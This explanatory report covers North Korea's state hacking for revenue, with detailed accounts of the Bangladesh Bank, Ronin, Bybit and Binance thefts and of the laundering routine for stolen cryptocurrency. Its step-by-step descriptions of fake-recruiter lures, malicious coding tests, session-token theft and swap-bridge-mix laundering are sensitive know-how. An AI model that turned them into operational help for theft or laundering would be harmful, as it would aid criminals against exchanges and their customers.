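# North Korea's hacking for revenue, and whether stolen AI assets could be sold

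## How North Korea came to earn money by hacking

North Korea steals far more money through hacking than any other government. Its hackers first targeted banks, and in 2016 they took $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh. They then moved to cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send to each other without a bank, and in October 2026 they took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, a record for a single theft. By the end of that month, they had stolen $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency.

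### Why the state needs foreign currency

Foreign sellers do not want North Korean won, so the state needs dollars, yuan or something else they will accept to import fuel, machinery or electronics. Its recorded trade brings in little. The Korea Times (2026), citing South Korean trade-agency figures, reported that North Korea exported $468.59 million worth of goods in 2025 and imported $2.66 billion. Its exports were the highest since 2017, when they totaled $1.77 billion.

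The pandemic caused part of the fall, and UN sanctions caused much of the rest. The Security Council responded to North Korea's nuclear and missile tests by banning its exports of coal and other minerals. In 2017 the council also barred member states from letting North Koreans earn income in their countries, and gave the states until 2019 to send the workers home.

North Korea still exports coal and sends workers abroad despite the bans on both. It shipped 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, some of it falsely labelled as Russian, according to a South Korean lawmaker in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), estimates that workers abroad earned the government $450 million to $800 million that year. The MSMT is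 a group of eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, that reports on breaches of the sanctions.

North Korea was using crime to fill part of the gap long before it could hack banks. From the 1970s, police in several countries caught North Korean diplomats with drugs and other contraband, and US officials later accused the state of printing "supernotes", counterfeit $100 bills of unusually high quality. The ruling party still has a secretive branch, Office 39, that manages foreign currency and illicit business for the leadership. More recently, the MSMT's governments found a team of software workers earning money for Office 39 in Dandong, on the Chinese side of the border.

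Stealing by bank transfer, unlike smuggling cigarettes or forged banknotes, doesn't require carrying anything across a border. In the mid-2010s North Korean hackers broke into banks and abused SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to instruct one another to move money. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) recounts that the early successes led the country's main intelligence agency to form a specialised team between 2016 and 2017 to steal cryptocurrency. Sanctions were tightening and the domestic economy was getting worse, while cryptocurrency companies were growing fast, with weak security and little regulation.

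### The hackers and their names

That agency is the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB). The state created it in 2009 by merging the army's Reconnaissance Bureau with two party organs, the Operations Department and Office 35, according to Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with informants inside the North. An overview hosted by the Federation of American Scientists lists six bureaus within the RGB, whose work ranges from clandestine operations to talks with the South. The MSMT places most of the hackers in the 3rd Bureau, which handles technical reconnaissance, and counts at least seven groups there. One MSMT member government thinks that Kim Jong Un probably keeps a direct line to the teams for important operations.

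| Group | Unit within the RGB | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | 110 Research Institute | The largest cryptocurrency thefts |
| Sapphire Sleet, also called CryptoCore | 110 Research Institute | Theft from cryptocurrency and other financial firms |
| Citrine Sleet | 110 Research Institute | Cryptocurrency theft, at times through fake trading software |
| Temp.Hermit | 110 Research Institute | The Sony Pictures hack of 2014, the Bangladesh theft, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 |
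| Kimsuky | 63 Research Center | Spying on officials, journalists and researchers through deceptive email |
| Andariel | Office 970 | Stealing defence and nuclear technology; ransomware against hospitals |

TraderTraitor brings in nearly all the stolen money. Between January 2024 and September 2025, it took about $2.58 billion of the $2.84 billion that the MSMT attributes to North Korea. TraderTraitor and Sapphire Sleet grew out of the team of 2016–17, which analysts used to treat as a single group under the names APT38 and BlueNoroff.

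Outsiders invented all the group names in the table. Security firms name sets of break-ins that share tools, servers and habits, and because each firm uses its own names, one group can have four or five. Microsoft's names for North Korean groups end in "Sleet", and CrowdStrike's end in "Chollima", after a winged horse of Korean legend. TraderTraitor is a US government name, which the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury used in a joint warning in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* (2026).

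The names of the units, such as 110 Research Institute, come from governments and UN investigators. The name "Bureau 121", which many older accounts use for the main hacking organisation, comes from defectors, and some governments adopted it. It is not in the MSMT's list of RGB units, and it is hard to say exactly which of today's units it would cover. "Lazarus Group" is an even looser term, which journalists and officials have applied to almost every group in the table. The MSMT uses it sparingly, and only for the four groups under the 110 Research Institute.

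The RGB seems to have a new name. In September 2025 a North Korean official statement mentioned a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau" for the first time, and South Korea's unification ministry presumed that the agency had expanded its collection and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). Daily NK's unnamed sources, whose claims outsiders cannot check, describe a decision in late June 2025 to combine satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence in one agency that can report directly to Kim. Neither account describes any change to the teams that steal money, and the MSMT still used the name "Reconnaissance General Bureau" a month after the statement.

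### How much they have stolen

Cryptocurrency moves on public ledgers, so analysts can tally these thefts far better than they could smuggling, though their totals still differ. TRM Labs counts 100 incidents since 2017, worth $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026 up to 30 October. Chainalysis, a rival firm, counted $6.75 billion to the end of 2025, including at least $2.02 billion in 2025, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*.

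TRM Labs' total can't be read as an update of Chainalysis's, because without 2026 it comes to $5.4 billion, about $1.35 billion less than Chainalysis counts through 2025. Different starting dates don't explain the gap. The Record says the Chainalysis count begins in 2022, while Chainalysis itself calls it an all-time total in its headline, and a later start should make its total smaller. More likely, the firms attribute different sets of thefts to North Korea. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, gives a minimum of roughly $13.5 billion. Adding the two big thefts of autumn 2026, from the exchanges Bitget and Binance, to the Chainalysis figure gives about the same amount.

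The MSMT counts more strictly, including only thefts that its governments could attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty, and values them at the time of the theft. Its totals are $1.19 billion for 2024 and $1.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025. In January 2026 the US State Department added $400 million for the three months since the MSMT's report, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). For 2025, at least, the government and Chainalysis figures are close.

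These figures are the amounts stolen, and the state receives less. After the Binance theft, the issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar) and the overseers of one blockchain network froze nearly $2.7 billion. Subtracting that leaves about $4.7 billion for 2026, before the launderers take their share. The totals probably also miss some thefts, because *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) points out that they cover only known and attributed hacks. The yearly figures vary widely because a few thefts are so large. Five make up $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' total, and one such theft can exceed the total for several ordinary years.

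Even the lower figures are very large for such a poor country. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, put the North's gross national income at $33.79 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). By Chainalysis's count, that year's thefts equaled about 6% of that income and more than four times recorded exports. They would nearly have covered the year's trade deficit of $2.19 billion. The $7.4 billion stolen in 2026 equals 22% of the 2025 income, or 14% after subtracting frozen funds. The full $7.4 billion is also more than twice the country's recorded imports and exports combined, which totaled $3.13 billion according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth for Third Consecutive Year*.

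These ratios are rough. Pyongyang publishes no economic statistics, so the Bank of Korea works from intelligence and trade data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*. Recorded exports also leave out smuggled coal and, more importantly, the weapons that North Korea sells to Russia. Including such income, the MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft supplied about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024, which would put total foreign currency income at around $3.6 billion. The share was down from 2023 even though the hackers stole more, because Russia's payments grew faster. Hacking is a main source of income for the state, but it was not the only large one even before the Binance theft.

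### What the money pays for

US officials and the MSMT's governments say the proceeds help fund nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The best evidence for this is that the thieves have ties to the weapons programmes. The Security Council sanctioned the RGB in 2016, and nearly all the hacking and overseas software work benefits organisations that the UN has sanctioned for their part in those programmes.

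The MSMT's governments also found specific deals in which North Korean officials used stablecoins to sell and transfer military equipment and to trade in copper, a raw material for munitions. Barnhart ties recent gains in North Korea's drone programme directly to the thefts and to the wages of its software workers abroad.

It is less certain how much of the missile programme hacking pays for. In 2023 US officials said that cybercrime funded about half of it, a figure that White repeats as a claim, but there is no published budget to check this against. Even a perfect trace of the stolen coins would not establish the share, because a stolen dollar spent on cooking oil frees another dollar for a missile.

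The MSMT expresses "high confidence" in its findings, but many of its footnotes cite only information from a participating state, which outsiders cannot check. Its members set it up outside the UN after Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea, which disbanded in 2024. Pyongyang calls the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). There is good evidence that some of the stolen money buys weapons, but nobody outside the regime can say how much.

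### Wages from false identities

North Korea's second source of income from computers is the IT worker scheme, in which trained programmers, many of them living in China or Russia, take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. Gerut (2026), in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, describes how the scheme works. The worker invents a résumé and software portfolio around a stolen identity, or rents the name of a willing American. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running alongside others in a "laptop farm" and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. The worker then does the job, often competently, and sends most of the salary to the state.

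Matthew Knoot ran such a farm from a house in Nashville between July 2022 and August 2023. Four companies paid more than $250,000 for the work, and the North Koreans gave him $15,100 of it. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison in May 2026.

Gerut cites a UN estimate that the whole IT worker scheme earns $250 million to $600 million a year, while CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* puts it at $350 million to $800 million as of 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile with the known headcount. The MSMT reports that the overwhelming majority of the workers are in China, where it counts 1,000 to 1,500, each earning up to $10,000 a month. Even if 1,500 workers earned $10,000 every month, they would bring in only $180 million a year. Either the count misses many workers, including those who work from inside North Korea, or the income estimates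 are too high.

The wages of workers abroad reach the weapons programmes more directly than the money the RGB steals does. South Korea's foreign ministry says that most of these workers come from the 313 General Bureau, according to The Asia Business Daily. That bureau belongs to the party's Munitions Industry Department, which oversees missile development. Some of the wages also go to organisations that build domestic infrastructure or buy consumer goods.

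The extent to which the IT workers are also hackers is disputed. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) objects that the MSMT treats the workers as an extension of the hacking programme, when earning wages and hacking are sometimes run as separate systems. The MSMT's own figures give this objection some support. It attributes nine thefts in 2024 to IT workers, worth about $23 million in total, or 2% of that year's total. But some workers pass what they learn inside a company to the hackers, and the 2% does not include the value of that help.

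### What else a hacker could take

A programmer employed by a technology company, or a hacker inside its network, may be able to reach assets other than money. Three of these have become very valuable with the growth of artificial intelligence.

An AI model is made up of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's consent. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their frontier models, the most capable of their time, but keep the weights secret.

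An API key is a secret string of characters that lets a program use a paid service, such as a company's AI model. The service bills the key's owner, so a thief who copies the key can use the service at the owner's expense until somebody notices and cancels the key.

Compute credits are prepaid or promotional balances that a cloud or AI company accepts as payment for computing. They stay in an account with the issuing company, so a thief has to take over the account or obtain credits by fraud.

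North Korea has a decade of practice turning stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money. Whether it could do the same with stolen AI model weights, keys or credits depends on what its operators have already stolen and sold, and on who would buy a stolen frontier model and at what price.

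## Four thefts: Bangladesh Bank, Axie Infinity, Bybit and Binance

A bank or cryptocurrency exchange pays out when it receives an instruction with proof that the sender is authorized. Between banks, the proof is a message from an authenticated terminal. On a blockchain, the shared ledger that records a cryptocurrency, it is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret number called a private key can make. North Korea's hackers have earned the most by getting a victim's own staff or machines to produce genuine proof for a false instruction. They did this to Bangladesh Bank in 2016, the company behind the game Axie Infinity in 2022, and the exchanges Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026.

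### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

Bangladesh's central bank keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and moves them by sending payment orders over SWIFT. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), written by an FBI agent, gives the most detailed public account of how hackers came to send such orders. It draws on about 100 search warrants for some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and on forensic work on the bank's computers.

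The hackers were looking up Bangladeshi banks online by 7 October 2014, weeks before they wrecked Sony Pictures' computers. On 29 January 2015, one of them posed as a job-seeker and sent ten emails to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, with a link to a supposed résumé. At least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the file by late February. In March the hackers installed a backdoor, a program that let them return. It disguised its communications as ordinary encrypted web traffic, which many monitoring systems ignore because they can't read it.

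The hackers then did not touch the payment system for about ten months. In May 2015 accomplices opened bank accounts in the Philippines under invented names to receive the money. In August the hackers sent the same job application to other banks in Bangladesh, and in December they sent false payment orders from a bank in Vietnam. Someone using an account with a North Korean internet address read a SWIFT user guide and looked up the codes that identify banks in payment orders.

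On 29 January 2016, a year to the day after the first emails, the hackers reached the machine that ran Bangladesh Bank's connection to SWIFT. They tried to log in at least four times, once using the name of a South American currency exchange that had no account on the Bangladeshi system. Shields concludes that they were running several break-ins at once and had mixed up their victims.

From that machine, the hackers could impersonate employees authorized to create payments. The orders came from the right terminal with the right authentication, so the Fed had no forged message to detect. Bangladesh Bank might still have noticed payments that nobody there had ordered, because its software printed each SWIFT message and recorded it in a database. The hackers' malware interfered with both the printing and the database, and they used other malware to delete the traces.

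They timed the orders for the evening of Thursday 4 February, Dhaka time, just before the Bangladeshi weekend of Friday and Saturday. Staff who came in on Friday found that the printer wasn't working and assumed it was an ordinary fault. By the time they fixed it on Saturday and saw the New York Fed's queries, the Fed had closed for its own weekend. On Monday the bank asked Manila to stop the payments, but the Philippines was on holiday for the lunar new year.

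Shields puts the attempted theft at close to $1 billion, and later investigations counted 35 orders worth $951 million. The Fed paid only five of them, largely by luck. Reuters reported later in 2016 that the Fed had held the other thirty for review because of the word "Jupiter". The receiving branch in Manila was on Jupiter Street, and a shipping company of that name, unconnected to the hackers, was under US sanctions over Iran.

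One of the five payments, for $20 million, went to Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank stopped it. According to press reports at the time, the hackers had misspelled "foundation" in the name of the intended recipient, a charity. The other four, worth $81 million, went to the Jupiter Street branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), which released the money when it reopened after the holiday. The launderers passed it through more bank accounts, a money-transfer business and casino junket operators, who bring in wealthy gamblers and handle their stakes. Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not yet cover casinos, and investigators lost track of most of the money there.

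A casino owner gave up $15 million, which the Philippine government returned. The other $66.4 million is still missing more than ten years after the theft, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026) reported in November. The bank filed a criminal case in Dhaka in March 2016 without naming a suspect. The police have since missed the deadline for their investigation report a hundred times, and the court has set the next one for 30 December 2026.

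Bangladesh has pursued RCBC in two countries. In September 2025 a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from RCBC, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025), but Bangladesh had recovered nothing through the order by the time of the bdnews24 report fourteen months later. In New York, Bangladesh Bank first sued in federal court in 2019 and now has a case in the state courts. An appeals court let that case proceed on 29 February 2024. The Business Standard's *NY Supreme Court rules in favour of BB in $81m theft case* presents the decision as a victory for Bangladesh Bank, but the court also dismissed three of the claims and dropped four defendants, according to The Daily Star's *NY court allows BB’s lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed*. The case was still open in April 2026, when the judge ruled on motion number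 57 in New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026).

The evidence that North Koreans carried out the theft is unusually concrete. The hackers used some of the same email accounts against Sony Pictures and Bangladesh Bank, and logged in to connected accounts from North Korean internet addresses. They installed one of their programs at the bank with a 24-character password, and investigators abroad found nearly the same string in another North Korean break-in. Shields has less conclusive evidence against the one man he names, Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at a state front company. He ties Park to the operation through email accounts that other people may also have used, and Park has never stood trial.

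### Axie Infinity's Ronin bridge, 2022

Cryptocurrency removed most of the delays that had limited Bangladesh Bank's losses. Blockchains run through weekends and holidays, and no bank clerk questions a misspelled name. The network completes a transfer with valid signatures within minutes and has no routine way to reverse it.

Axie Infinity is an online game in which players breed and trade cartoon creatures for cryptocurrency. Its Vietnamese developer, Sky Mavis, ran the game on its own blockchain, Ronin. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge." They deposited ether, the currency of the larger Ethereum blockchain, and received the same amount to spend on Ronin. The deposits stayed locked on Ethereum until validators, the computers that approve withdrawals, signed to release them. Ronin had nine validators, and a withdrawal needed signatures from any five.

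Splitting the authority in this way protects the money only if a thief has to break into several organisations, and Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. According to Sky Mavis, the Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator, let the company sign on its behalf in November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling to serve a surge of new players. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, so a hacker who controlled Sky Mavis's network could still get all five signatures.

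The hackers got in through a fake job offer, according to a July 2022 report by the news site The Block, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter. People claiming to represent a nonexistent company approached Sky Mavis staff on LinkedIn. After several rounds of interviews, they offered one engineer a job with very generous pay and sent the offer as a PDF. When the engineer opened it, spyware entered the company's systems, and the hackers used that access to take over its four validators. Sky Mavis has confirmed only part of this account. It said that a phishing attack had compromised an employee who had since left, but it gave no date for the break-in, so the public does not know how long the hackers had access.

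On 23 March 2022 the hackers made two withdrawals, of 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a stablecoin. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. The FBI, which blamed the Lazarus Group and APT38 that April, valued the loss at about $620 million, though it was closer to $540 million at prices on the day of the theft. The hackers got everything they tried to take, and investigators later recovered only a small part of it. Sky Mavis raised the number of signatures required for a withdrawal from five to eight, and repaid its players with the help of a $150 million investment round led by Binance.

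### The fake recruiter

In the Bangladesh Bank theft the hackers posed as a job applicant, but by 2022 they were posing as recruiters, a much better disguise for a thief. An applicant can't choose who opens the application, while a recruiter can search professional profiles for an engineer who works on the right system. The engineer expects a recruiter to ask about current duties and to set a test. Someone who is thinking of leaving also has good reason not to tell colleagues about the conversation.

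The FBI's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024) warned that North Korean hackers' approaches could fool even people who know security well. The hackers study a target's background before making contact, and they may chat for a long time before sending anything harmful. According to The Record, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, had reported a year earlier that the hackers set up fake accounts as developers or recruiters on GitHub, LinkedIn, Slack and Telegram. They mostly targeted people at cryptocurrency companies, but also those companies' suppliers.

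The harmful file is often a coding test. Programmers routinely download and run other people's code, so a request to fix a small project as part of an interview doesn't look odd. If the candidate runs the project on a work computer, the hidden code can do whatever that person can do. It can also copy session tokens, the strings that keep a user logged in to a service. Someone with a token can often skip the password and the second login step, because the real user has already completed both.

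The Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost about $308 million in this way in May 2024. According to the FBI, a TraderTraitor hacker posing as a recruiter sent a test to an employee of Ginco, the company that supplied the exchange's wallet software. The hackers used that employee's session to get into Ginco's communications, then altered a genuine payment request from a DMM employee. Nine months later, the same group also attacked Bybit through a supplier.

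### Bybit, 2025

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept most of its ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay on devices without an internet connection. Several managers had to approve each transfer, each using a separate hardware device. Bybit prepared the transfers and collected the managers' signatures through a web application from another company, Safe.

On 4 February 2025 hackers took over a Safe developer's laptop, according to the investigation Safe published with the security firm Mandiant. The developer had apparently run a malicious project that looked like a stock-trading simulator. The investigators suspected that someone had tricked the developer into running it, but they did not recover the conversation. The hackers copied the session tokens for Safe's cloud account and kept to the developer's working hours to blend in.

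On 19 February the hackers altered the code of the web page that Safe's customers used. The change took effect only for transactions from particular wallets, including Bybit's, so other customers saw nothing unusual. Two days later Bybit's managers began a routine transfer of ether out of the cold wallet. The page showed the amount and destination they expected but sent a different instruction to their hardware devices.

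On Ethereum, this kind of shared wallet is a small program that holds the money and pays out when enough people have signed. The false instruction replaced Bybit's program with one the hackers had written. Hardware signing devices are meant partly to catch such a switch, because they have their own screens and do not rely on the web page. But the signers' devices could not translate this kind of instruction into plain words and showed strings of code instead. To find the fraud, a signer would have had to decode the strings by hand, for a transfer that looked routine on a page they used all the time. The signers, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved it.

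The managers' signatures were all genuine, and the hackers never obtained a private key. Once the managers had signed, the hackers controlled the wallet and took more than 400,000 ether and some related tokens from it. About two minutes later they put the original code back on Safe's website. The South China Morning Post's *FBI says North Korea stole US$1.5 billion from crypto exchange ByBit* reports that Bybit first described the theft as a hacker gaining control of an ether wallet and sending its holdings to an unknown address.

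The hackers emptied the wallet 17 days after compromising the developer's laptop. They stole about $1.5 billion in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft, and Bybit's partners froze or recovered only about $43 million in the first days. The exchange stayed open by borrowing ether to cover withdrawals.

Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to TraderTraitor. Technical details were emerging the same week, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*. The FBI alert lists about fifty addresses that had held the stolen money, so that exchanges could block them, but doesn't explain why the FBI blames North Korea. Outsiders can therefore check much less of this attribution than of Shields's attribution of the Bangladesh Bank theft.

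### Binance, 2026

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, published its first report on the October theft on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. The report describes an operation that began in June and went through the computers of three engineers. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) follows the report in the most detail and uses its labels for the engineers, A, B and C.

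Engineer A worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets. In June he searched for Homebrew, a free tool that programmers use to install software on Apple computers, and clicked on an advertisement for a version that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed all related credentials. This standard response locked the hackers out, but they had already learned what Engineer A did and who else worked on the wallets.

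Engineer B was looking for a new job. In September someone posing as a project director saw from his profile that he worked at Binance and wrote to him on a genuine recruitment platform. His first interviewer posed as a human resources officer and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. He also had a video call with a man posing as the chief executive, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Near the end of another interview, the recruiters told him to download an assignment, which he did on his work computer. Its code ran while he was setting up the project and replaced part of a legitimate programming tool with a malicious copy. Binance's security software missed it.

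On 20 October the hackers used Engineer B's computer to get into an AI tool that Binance runs for its staff. They used the tool to help take control of two more computers, those of Engineer A and of Engineer C, who wrote wallet software. Muncaster does not explain what the tool normally did or how the hackers used it to reach the other computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that too many people could use it or that it had too many permissions. Companies often give such tools standing access to code and computers across the business, and a hacker with one employee's login may be able to use all of that access.

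Ori Segal, a security executive, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new thing in the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI. The published sequence supports him, since poisoned downloads, sham interviews and stolen credentials all appear in earlier North Korean thefts. In Binance's account, the tool only got the hackers from one engineer's computer to two others, though Constantin writes that they used it to take control of the wallets. Hackers moved around inside Bangladesh Bank in 2016 without an AI tool. The tool probably saved the Binance hackers time, and they might have found another route without it.

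Engineer A's computer held a token with permission to deploy containers, the packages in which companies run programs on their servers. On the evening of 29 October the hackers logged in to Engineer C's computer and used the token to start a container inside Binance's systems. From there they ran a script against the service that signs transactions for the hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that an exchange can pay its customers automatically. The service was software and signed the transactions they requested, so the hackers didn't have to deceive a group of managers as they had at Bybit.

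The first transfers left at 20:05 UTC. In four minutes the hackers took 233.46 million XRP from five hot wallets, then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. TRM Labs counts about $6.36 billion leaving across ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance puts the total at $6.3 billion.

The last unauthorised transfer went out at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance had suspended withdrawals after an internal alert about large transfers, but this did not stop the hackers, whose authorisations did not depend on customers' withdrawals. Binance had no procedure for revoking those authorisations and had to devise one while the money was leaving. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen about $2.85 billion. The exchange shut for several days and used its reserves to replace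 what its customers had lost.

The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor within three days (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. The sham interview, the attack on the signing system and the rapid movement of the money all fit the group's record. There may be less evidence than usual from inside Binance because, according to its chief executive, Richard Teng, the hackers' software destroyed itself and its traces as it went.

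Binance's account may also change. It first said that the theft began with a single compromised laptop, then reported further points of entry as it investigated. Binance also has an interest in describing the attack as very sophisticated, but some of the failures were ordinary. An engineer could run a stranger's code on a work computer, three months after hackers had infected a colleague's machine and two years after the FBI warned about sham interviews. A token that could start programs next to the signing service was stored on a laptop, and according to Binance, nobody else had to approve its use. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that companies should expect staff to interview for other jobs on company time, and should limit what they can download and run. He said developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of their work.

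### What the thefts have in common

| Theft | Way in | Time inside | How the hackers got valid authorisation | Taken | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | False job application | About a year | Control of the bank's SWIFT terminal | $81 million | About $870 million |
| Ronin bridge, 2022 | Fake job offer | Not made public | Five of nine validators | About $620 million | Nothing at the time |
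| Bybit, 2025 | Supplier's developer | 17 days | Managers misled into signing | About $1.5 billion | About $43 million |
| Binance, 2026 | Sham interview, after a tampered tool in June | One to two months after the interview | Stolen token that gave access to the signing service | About $6.3 billion | About $2.85 billion, frozen afterwards |

The hackers can spend months preparing a theft that lasts minutes. They opened accounts in Manila nine months before they needed them, and they returned to Binance three months after losing their first foothold. They moved faster against Bybit, needing less than three weeks once they were inside Safe. Few criminals could pay a team to work for months without income, but a state can. Greig cites Chainalysis figures showing that the average reported loss per North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, though the Binance theft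 greatly raises the 2026 average.

In every case, the hackers got in through individual employees, who were software engineers at Sky Mavis, Safe and Binance. None of the victims lost money through a break in the encryption that protects payments. The hackers looked for the point where an instruction becomes valid, which has moved as the industry changed its defences. Ronin spread its keys over nine validators, so the hackers found the company that could use five of them. At Bybit, which kept its keys offline, they changed what the people holding the keys saw on their screens.

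These thefts are the hackers' greatest successes, so they make the method look more reliable than it is. Binance says it detected and blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, before and around the time of the one that got through. Michael Barnhart, the DTEX researcher, told AsiaOne that the exchange was "just getting barraged". By that count, the hackers failed dozens of times against one company. They needed only one success, and the failed attempts may have used up little more than some malware and a few invented recruiters.

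The token that opened Binance's wallets was a secret much like an API key, so hackers could use the same methods to steal AI assets. But in all four thefts the hackers stole money, or something they could exchange for money within hours, and did not have to find a customer.

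## How stolen cryptocurrency becomes usable money

In March 2024 thieves took ether worth $62.5 million from Munchables, a blockchain game, and gave it back the next day. They were probably North Korean IT workers, one of them a developer on the game, according to the MSMT. They had prepared the theft well but not the laundering. Munchables ran on a small blockchain called Blast. The outside services that moved coins from Blast to other blockchains took at most 3 ether at a time, so the thieves would have needed nearly 6,000 transfers. Blast's own service had no such limit but made users wait 14 days. The thieves had cashed out $6,220 by the time they spoke to Blast's creator and returned the money.

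Exchanges that obey the law will freeze stolen coins on arrival, so North Korea's main hacking groups follow a laundering routine, which the MSMT breaks into nine steps. In outline, the launderers swap the stolen coins for ones that nobody can freeze, move these between blockchains and mix them with other people's coins. Just before cashing out, they convert the coins into stablecoins, which they pass to a broker in exchange for ordinary money.

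### Swapping into coins that nobody can freeze

The issuer of a stablecoin such as USDT or USDC controls the program that records who owns the tokens. The issuer can freeze the tokens at an address, and sometimes it can also destroy them and issue new ones to the victim. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so the hackers first swap whatever else they have stolen into those two coins, or into DAI, a stablecoin without a central issuer. They do this on decentralised exchanges, which are programs that trade coins automatically without checking customers' identities.

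Stablecoin issuers froze some of the cryptocurrency stolen from Binance before the hackers could exchange it. Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep of the wallets, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which cites TRM Labs. White estimates that by the next day, these two stablecoins made up about $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion frozen. Other totals are slightly lower, ranging from the nearly $2.7 billion that TRM Labs counted on 30 October to the $2.85 billion figure still in use in late November.

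That is between 42% and 48% of what the hackers took, compared with about 3% in the first days after the Bybit theft. Most of the difference comes from what was in the wallets. Bybit lost ether and related tokens, while Binance's hot wallets also held large amounts of USDT and USDC. Without those two stablecoins, the frozen share of the Binance theft falls to roughly 15%. The industry responded better than it had to Bybit, but a thief who takes only ether would still keep most of it.

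A freeze also doesn't always get the money back. White expected that Binance would almost certainly recover the stablecoins, because Tether and Circle can reissue them. Various blockchain services, which can pause a transfer or refuse to process it, froze the other $600 million or so. Coins frozen this way usually stay in a wallet that only the thief has the key to, and returning them would mean changing the service's rules afterwards, if that is possible at all. By 22 November, Binance had still not confirmed how much it had received, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

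### Crossing blockchains and mixing

Once the stolen money is in ether, the launderers usually move it to Bitcoin through bridges and instant exchanges. An investigator then has to match a deposit on one blockchain with a withdrawal of a different coin on another, among thousands of other customers' transactions. Some services choose the route automatically, and the user may never see which bridges the money crossed. About 95% of the Bybit money went through decentralised services, according to research by the investigation firm ZeroShadow cited in *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026).

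Mixers pool coins from many people and pay out the same amounts to new addresses. A coinjoin does something similar by combining many senders and recipients in a single transaction, so the ledger doesn't show whose coins went where. Some North Korean hackers have also spent stolen coins on renting computing power to mine new ones.

The launderers can then wait. In 2022 North Korea still held $170 million in unlaundered coins from thefts going back to 2017, according to 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026). When the launderers are ready to sell, they often mix the bitcoin again, move it to a blockchain called Tron and change it into USDT, because brokers who pay out yuan or dollars want a coin with a steady dollar value. The money is then back in a coin that Tether can freeze, so the launderers hold USDT only briefly to reduce the risk. In July 2024 Tether froze a wallet belonging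 to Huione, a Cambodian financial group, reportedly after about $35 million from the DMM Bitcoin theft had arrived there.

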